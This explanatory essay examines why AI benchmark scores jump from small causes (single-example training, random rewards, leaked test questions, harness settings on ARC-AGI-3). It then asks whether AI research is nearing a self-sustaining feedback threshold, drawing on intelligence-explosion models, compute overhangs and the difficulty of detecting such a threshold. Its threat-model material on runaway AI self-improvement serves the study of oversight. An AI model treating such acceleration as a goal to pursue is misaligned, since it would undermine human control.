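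In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on a single question about the pressure of wind on a sail. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on about 1,200 questions gave the same score. Across six mathematics tests, the average score rose from 17.6% to 35.7% with the single question and to 35.9% with the larger set.

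Much of the improvement came from better formatting, because the original model often didn't give its answer in a form the marking program could read. Wang and colleagues estimate that correcting the format accounts for 29.0 points of the 37.6-point gain on MATH-500, and for 11.1 of the 18.1 points across the six tests. By that estimate, the real improvement on MATH-500 was 8.6 points, less than a quarter of the headline figure.

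The cause was also small only in the amount of data. The team copied the question to fill batches of 128 and had the model answer each copy eight times, for more than a thousand rounds, which adds up to over a million attempts at one problem. Most of the other single questions they tried also raised the MATH-500 score by about 30 points, so the choice of problem mattered less than one might expect. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that one well-chosen mathematics question can also improve answers in physics, chemistry and biology, and a question designed to combine several skills works better than natural ones.

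### Rewards from a coin toss

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues went further and trained a larger model in the same family, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with random rewards, which carried no information about whether its answers were correct. Its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers and 24.1 when they rewarded wrong ones. Random rewards brought little or no improvement in models from other families, Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

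A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so whatever the Qwen model gained must have been in it beforehand. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, Qwen's habit of solving problems by writing out a computer program. Qwen can't run the program, but its answers tend to be better when it writes one. It did this in about 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards. Asking the model to use code, without any training, raised its score by about 15 points.

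But random rewards should favour no habit, because on average the pushes up and down cancel out. Shao and colleagues traced the bias to a safety limit in the training method, which stops rewarding a word once its probability has risen more than about 20% above its old value. A word that began at 2% reaches this limit at 2.4%. Further rewards then have no effect, but penalties still lower it. A word that began at 85% can never reach its limit, which would be 102%. A similar limit keeps a word's probability from falling too far. Overall, the model does more of what it already did most. When the team switched the limit off, random rewards no longer brought a consistent gain.

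*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also concludes that under random rewards the limit mainly makes the model's choices more predictable. That helps if the approach the model already uses most is a good one, but it can just as easily lock in a mediocre one. This would explain why the result depended on the model family.

In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning with correct rewards. The trained models solved more questions when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved at least as many when given hundreds. If a model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, it will almost certainly get it right at least once in 100 tries. Training that raises its rate to 90% looks like a jump of 80 points, even though the model could already find the answer. The result suggests that much of the training in 2025 drew out existing abilities,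 but it doesn't show that longer or better training could never add new ones.

### The leaked test questions

Besides the habit of writing code, Qwen may have brought memorized test questions from its earlier training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also often gave the right answer after seeing only part of the question. A Llama model completed 3.8% of the questions. On a test published after Qwen's release, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero.

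To get a clean test, the researchers generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any model's training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, but random or inverted rewards did not, and there was no sign of the large gains from random rewards seen earlier.

One clean test doesn't prove that leakage caused the whole effect on MATH-500. The model's coding habit may help less with long arithmetic expressions than with competition problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* studied random rewards using training questions that its authors believe Qwen had not seen, and proposes how such rewards could help even without leakage. However, the leakage at issue is in the test questions, which Qwen may have seen even if the training questions were new to it.

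*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes layers in the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recalling stored answers. The analysis treats any question the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked. That assumes part of what needs proving, since a model that had only learned to write more code would also get some of those questions right.

Whether the random rewards brought out a useful habit or memorized answers, the model had acquired them in its original training, so the small trigger depended on a much larger earlier effort. The competing explanations differ on whether the model became any better at mathematics. If its score jumped because it recalled answers, its ability hardly improved.

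### One model, two scores

A model's score can jump without any change to the model. ARC Prize's test ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and a model scores well only if it needs few moves compared with a human player. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives OpenAI's latest model a score of 62.7% with one harness (the software that connects the model to the game) and 99.9% with another.

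The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the record when it grows too long. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
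|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two famous scores, 99.9% with the software and 62.7% without it, come from different effort levels. The software adds 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. It also saved money, because the 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the 62.7% run cost about $26,000.

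OpenAI had described the same effect in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It said the official software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record when it became too long, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games.

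These settings were cheap and simple, and already existed in OpenAI's products. But with similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% and Astra nearly 100%. The two results come from different sets of games, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that wide suggests most of Astra's lead comes from the model itself. Good memory was a precondition for showing the ability but could not supply it alone.

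Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* says that the company's software enabled Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model released before Astra, to score 99.95%, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. The company was testing its own product, and the two scores may not come from the same games. If the result holds up on ARC Prize's hidden games, an older model also had most of the necessary ability and lacked only the right software.

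Astra received both of its scores on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't measure progress over time. Many reports nevertheless compare its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra. That is still a large rise between two models from one company, and ARC Prize calls it a noticeable step in what the leading models can do.

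ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because they serve different purposes. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other harness is closer to how people use the model. Someone watching for sudden advances could not have told from the Standard score alone that a change of settings would let the model solve nearly all of the remaining games.

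## Is AI research near a threshold now, and could anyone tell?

Fermi's team could predict from the neutron count when their pile would become critical. As k, the multiplication factor, approached 1, the count rose roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − k), so its inverse fell towards zero. After adding each layer, they could plot the inverse, draw a line through the latest points and see at which layer it would reach zero.

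The Chicago readings show that this works well only close to the threshold. A straight line through the inverse counts at layers 51 and 54 meets zero between layers 55 and 56, but a line through those at layers 15 and 19 meets zero at about layer 24, more than 30 layers too early. The count rises as a pile grows even if the materials are too poor for it ever to become critical, so Fermi's team corrected for the pile's size before drawing the line.

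To do the same for AI research, an observer would need a measure of how strongly improvements lead to further improvements, and the value at which the outcome changes. Economists have proposed such measures. The observer would also have to separate this feedback from everything else that speeds up research, which is much harder.

### Feedback against diminishing returns

Better AI can help researchers to improve AI, but improvements also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. A simple equation sets these effects against each other:

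dy/dt = y^(1−β)

Here y is the level of AI technology, dy/dt is how fast it improves, and β measures how far diminishing returns outweigh feedback. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate relative to the current level, which is y^(−β). If β is above 0, this rate falls as the technology improves. If β is 0, growth is exponential. If β is below 0, the rate keeps rising, and y becomes infinite in a finite time.

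With β at 0.5 and a starting level of 1, the technology reaches a level of 100 after 18 units of time. With β at −0.5, it reaches 100 after 1.8 units and becomes infinite after 2. No real technology can become infinite, so the equation must stop applying before then.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimate a closely related number, the returns to software research. This is how many times AI software doubles in capacity each time the total research done so far doubles. In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month. One AI writes two papers in two months, and these double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can now run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half, so progress slows down. But if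 the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half. If each later doubling also needs 50% more papers than the last, infinitely many doublings take a total of eight months.

The dividing line is at returns of 1, where each doubling takes exactly twice as much research as the one before. In the equation, β = 1/returns − 1.

| Returns to research | β | Length of each doubling compared with the last |
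|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 times as long |
| 0.7 | 0.43 | 1.35 times |
| 1 | 0 | The same |
| 1.4 | −0.29 | 0.82 times |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.71 times |
| 4 | −0.75 | 0.59 times |

Epoch AI's central estimate of the returns for image recognition is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These figures measure efficiency and leave out new abilities, so Eth and Davidson raise their overall guess to between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 if the supply of computing power stops growing, because all the historical gains came while that supply was growing fast.

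At one end of that last range, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and at the other it takes about 30% less time. The estimates also measure research effort by the number of researchers, which ignores changes in the researchers' quality and equipment. So the available evidence doesn't settle whether β would be above or below 0.

Progress could be fast even below the threshold. If AI took over software research and the first doubling took a month, returns of 0.7 would still give a roughly 30-fold improvement in just under a year.

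*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to several research fields that help one another, and adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other fields lead to infinite growth within six years. Other fields and the wider economy can therefore help push the system over a threshold. But the simulation assumes that AI already does all software research, so it does not estimate how close today's research is to a threshold.

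### Gradual automation and the length of a round

AI is unlikely to take over all research tasks at once. In *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe a transition that begins when adding 1% more AI workers speeds up progress a tenth as much as adding 1% more people, and ends when it does so nine-tenths as much. They think the transition could take anything from months to decades. They expect it to be quickest in software, where the tasks are less varied, entirely virtual and well covered by online data. Even in software, training a leading model takes about three months. New chip technology takes many months to reach production, and new chip factories take years to build.

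Steady automation can still produce a sharp acceleration towards the end. If AI does a share f of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their old speed, then:

speed of research = old speed ÷ (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed of research, automating 90% makes it ten times as fast, and automating 95% makes it 20 times as fast. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill cite very speculative estimates, as they call them, that full automation would at first speed up software progress by two to 20 times.

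In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord points out that equations like the one above treat feedback as instant, but a better AI speeds up research only after its developers have built it. If every round of improvement takes three months, only four fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount, so growth can never become infinite, whatever the value of β. It can still be enormous, since a level that starts at 2 and is squared every round reaches 65,536 within the year.

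Growth can become infinite only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first round takes eight weeks and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 16 weeks. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could keep shortening rounds like this. Eth and Davidson expect some shortening, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to train faster. A 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for building a larger model.

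AI progress could accelerate greatly without any jumps. By one common estimate, AI software has become about three times as efficient each year. If its efficiency instead doubled every month and a new system appeared every three months, progress would be more than seven times as fast, yet each system would add less than two years of progress at the old rate. For one new system to add ten years of progress, it would probably need a large store of something that earlier systems could not use.

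### Computing and knowledge in store

An overhang is a stock of unused resources that a new idea could exploit at once. It is a precondition for a sudden jump, much as a slab of snow above a weak layer is for an avalanche, and it can build up for years before anything visible happens.

Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg set out the hardware version in their 2010 paper *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity*. If computers keep getting cheaper while nobody knows how to write human-level software, whoever eventually writes it will have plenty of computing power to run it on. Its effects could therefore be more sudden the longer it takes to write.

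The stock of computing power is now very large. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the computers needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Leading companies at the time each had only a few hundred people working on software research. But the number of copies is a poor guide to how much work they could do. If the first AI to match human experts needs thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. The size of the overhang therefore depends on the efficiency of a system that nobody has built.

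Companies already keep these computers busy. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went on experiments and other work that didn't directly produce a released model. A new method would have to displace that work, and perhaps services that customers pay for. But reassigning computers is far quicker than building new ones, so for a good enough idea, the existing computers would be almost as available as idle ones.

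The stock of computing also grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, so roughly 70% of it is less than a year old. At that rate, it grows about 11-fold in two years. The advantage of a scale-dependent improvement like the transformer roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in computing, so such an improvement would bring roughly twice the gain if it were discovered two years later.

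Lukas Gloor, who writes about risks from AI, has applied the idea of an overhang to human knowledge and culture. An AI that suddenly became able to learn from books as well as a good student could take in centuries of work without having to repeat it. Language models have already learned part of this material, but researchers can't tell how much more a better learner would get from it.

### Experiments need computers too

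A million AI researchers would be of limited use if they had to queue for computers to test their ideas. If researchers spend half their time waiting for results, replacing them with an AI that thought infinitely fast would only double the pace of research. Computing power and the number of researchers both grew over the period that Eth and Davidson studied, so some of the progress credited to the researchers may have come from the extra computing power.

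Whether AI research is near a threshold depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. Two economists who later co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* tried to measure this by looking at how AI companies responded to changes in the price of labour relative to computing. Their results were inconclusive.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could experiment at that scale. Small experiments can also substitute for large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could also find bugs before starting a run, stop hopeless runs early, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as prompting.

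These replies are strongest for improvements that work equally well at every scale. A small experiment is useful only if its result also holds for the largest models, and the transformer's advantage over older designs was much smaller in small tests than in large ones. If testing an idea takes 1% of a company's computers, the company can run only 100 such tests at a time. More efficient software would let each test train a more capable model, but would not make room for more tests. A shortage of computers would therefore slow the search for ideas whose benefits depend on scale more than it would slow other research. Those ideas have probably brought the largest efficiency gains so far.

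The shortage might also make returns fall faster than in the past. Each increase in computing power has let researchers try methods that nobody could test before, including some easy ones. With a fixed stock of computers, they would have to keep searching at a scale that others had already explored. But the stock is still growing quickly, and an AI that earned more money could pay for more computers. The fixed-computer case is useful for testing whether software alone could sustain an acceleration, but it isn't a forecast.

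### A rough reading from 2026

In September 2026, the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues tried to estimate how close AI research is to its threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks when progress would keep speeding up by itself, even if the supply of human researchers and computers stopped growing. The condition has three parts:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × AI capability gained from better efficiency > 1

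Each part compares percentage changes. The return to research is the growth in efficiency divided by the growth in research effort. Both have been growing about threefold a year, so the team sets the return at 1, the dividing line in the table above.

The team measures AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In the past, using ten times as much computing power for training has raised the score by about 15 points, and the team assumes that a tenfold gain in efficiency does the same. Each additional point then requires roughly 15% more efficiency. If each point makes AI research at least 15% more productive, it leads to enough extra research to keep progress accelerating.

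Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% a point since AI coding agents appeared, or about 0.6 of the threshold, and they think it is rising. In their model, feedback of that strength would eventually multiply the effect of growth in outside research effort by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5. At 12% a point, the factor would be 5. This is the same formula as for the Chicago pile, and each further percentage point would raise the factor by more than the last.

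But this reading is very uncertain, because the threshold depends on numbers that nobody has measured well. Estimates of efficiency growth at the largest scales range from about 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. In the team's formula, 2.5-fold growth raises the threshold to about 18% a point, while tenfold growth lowers it to about 7%, which the estimated 9% would already exceed.

An error in the estimate of research effort could move the threshold in the opposite direction. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The team assumes such work is still a small part of total effort. If effort were growing ninefold a year instead of threefold, the return to research would be half as large and the threshold would be about 30% a point.

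The 9% is also weaker evidence than a neutron count because it comes from engineers' own reports of how much faster they work with AI. Technical workers surveyed by METR, which measures AI abilities, estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. A report on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about four times, also based on self-reports. If the index rose by 15 points over the same period, a fourfold gain would be nearly 10% per point and a twofold gain under 5%. Anthropic also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but extra code speeds up research only to the extent that writing code was slowing it down.

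None of these figures comes from a controlled trial. In a note published by METR (2026), two of the team call the calibration "very loose" and meant as a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The 9% estimate is therefore better evidence that feedback exists and is increasing than that it is still below the threshold.

Even a reading above 1 might not last. AI may become very good at improving one part of the training process but help little with another, and progress then depends on the part that AI can't improve. Some parts also have natural limits. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI progress speeds up for a while and then slows again. They add that AI might become much better at improving algorithms without improving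 as quickly at the broader work that matters to the economy.

### Fast progress and feedback look alike

An observer who lacked such estimates might try to detect the threshold by watching whether AI progress speeds up. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains why this could fail. He defines a reproduction number for AI research:

R = share of the benefit that gets through × possible benefit to later research ÷ rate at which research gets harder

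Small gains grow from one round to the next if R is above 1, and fade if it is below. For example, an advance could make later research 30% more productive, but half of that benefit is lost because people take time to check and use the AI's work. If the same advance also makes further progress 20% harder to achieve, R is 0.5 × 0.3 ÷ 0.2, or 0.75. An ordinary improvement in how the company checks the work, letting 70% of the benefit through, would then raise R to 1.05 and take research over the threshold with no change to the AI itself.

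The speed of progress doesn't appear in this formula. A company that doubles its spending may advance much faster, but in Burtsev's basic model the extra spending speeds up both the feedback and the rate at which research gets harder, so R stays the same. Progress can therefore be rapid when R is below 1, and may at first look ordinary when R is above 1.

As at Chicago, growth just past the threshold could be very slow. Suppose a round lasts six months, R is 1.1, and, without feedback, the growing difficulty of research would erase almost two-thirds of any extra gain within a year. By Burtsev's equation, a small extra gain would then take more than ten years to double. Nobody could detect such slow growth in a chart of test scores, especially while budgets and staff were growing severalfold each year. Fermi's team didn't have this problem, because the pile's own supply of stray neutrons grew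 slowly and predictably.

Looking at one company at a time could also be misleading, since companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own work and gain another 0.5 from the other's advances, through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they have an R of 1.1. A regulator who tested each company separately would conclude that both were safely below the threshold. Greater secrecy could therefore slow the field as a whole, even if it helped the company that kept the secrets.

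### What companies could measure and what nobody can

AI companies could supply much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much of their research budget goes on people, experiments and AI labour, and how much computing went into models trained since 2024. With several years of such data, researchers could track the strength of the feedback and extrapolate to the point where it would reach 1. The team calls this arguably the most important measurement for judging whether acceleration will become self-sustaining. It would also be the closest equivalent to plotting the inverse neutron count.

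Other questions would need experiments. A company could give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare their progress, which would show how far one can replace the other. As a cheaper alternative, the economists suggest asking managers to estimate how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both. A randomized trial could also give some researchers a newer model and others an older one, then compare their productivity directly instead of relying on self-reports. The length of each round is easier to establish, because companies know when they started and finished every model.

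Even good data would allow only a short extrapolation, and the estimates for AI research can't yet show whether it is at the equivalent of layer 19 or layer 54 of the pile. Each new layer of the pile was much like the last, but the relationship between AI capability and research productivity may change as AI takes on different tasks.

Today's productivity figures describe only research done with known methods. If AI lacks some important ability, as the missing-piece argument supposes, those figures can't show how much a new idea that supplied it would speed up research. Burtsev notes that a new architecture could raise R by increasing the benefit that AI brings to research or by opening up new problems to work on. Observers can count the computers already available to run such an idea, which helps to put an upper limit on its immediate effect. But they can't tell from that count whether someone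 will find the idea next year or in 20 years, or whether it exists.
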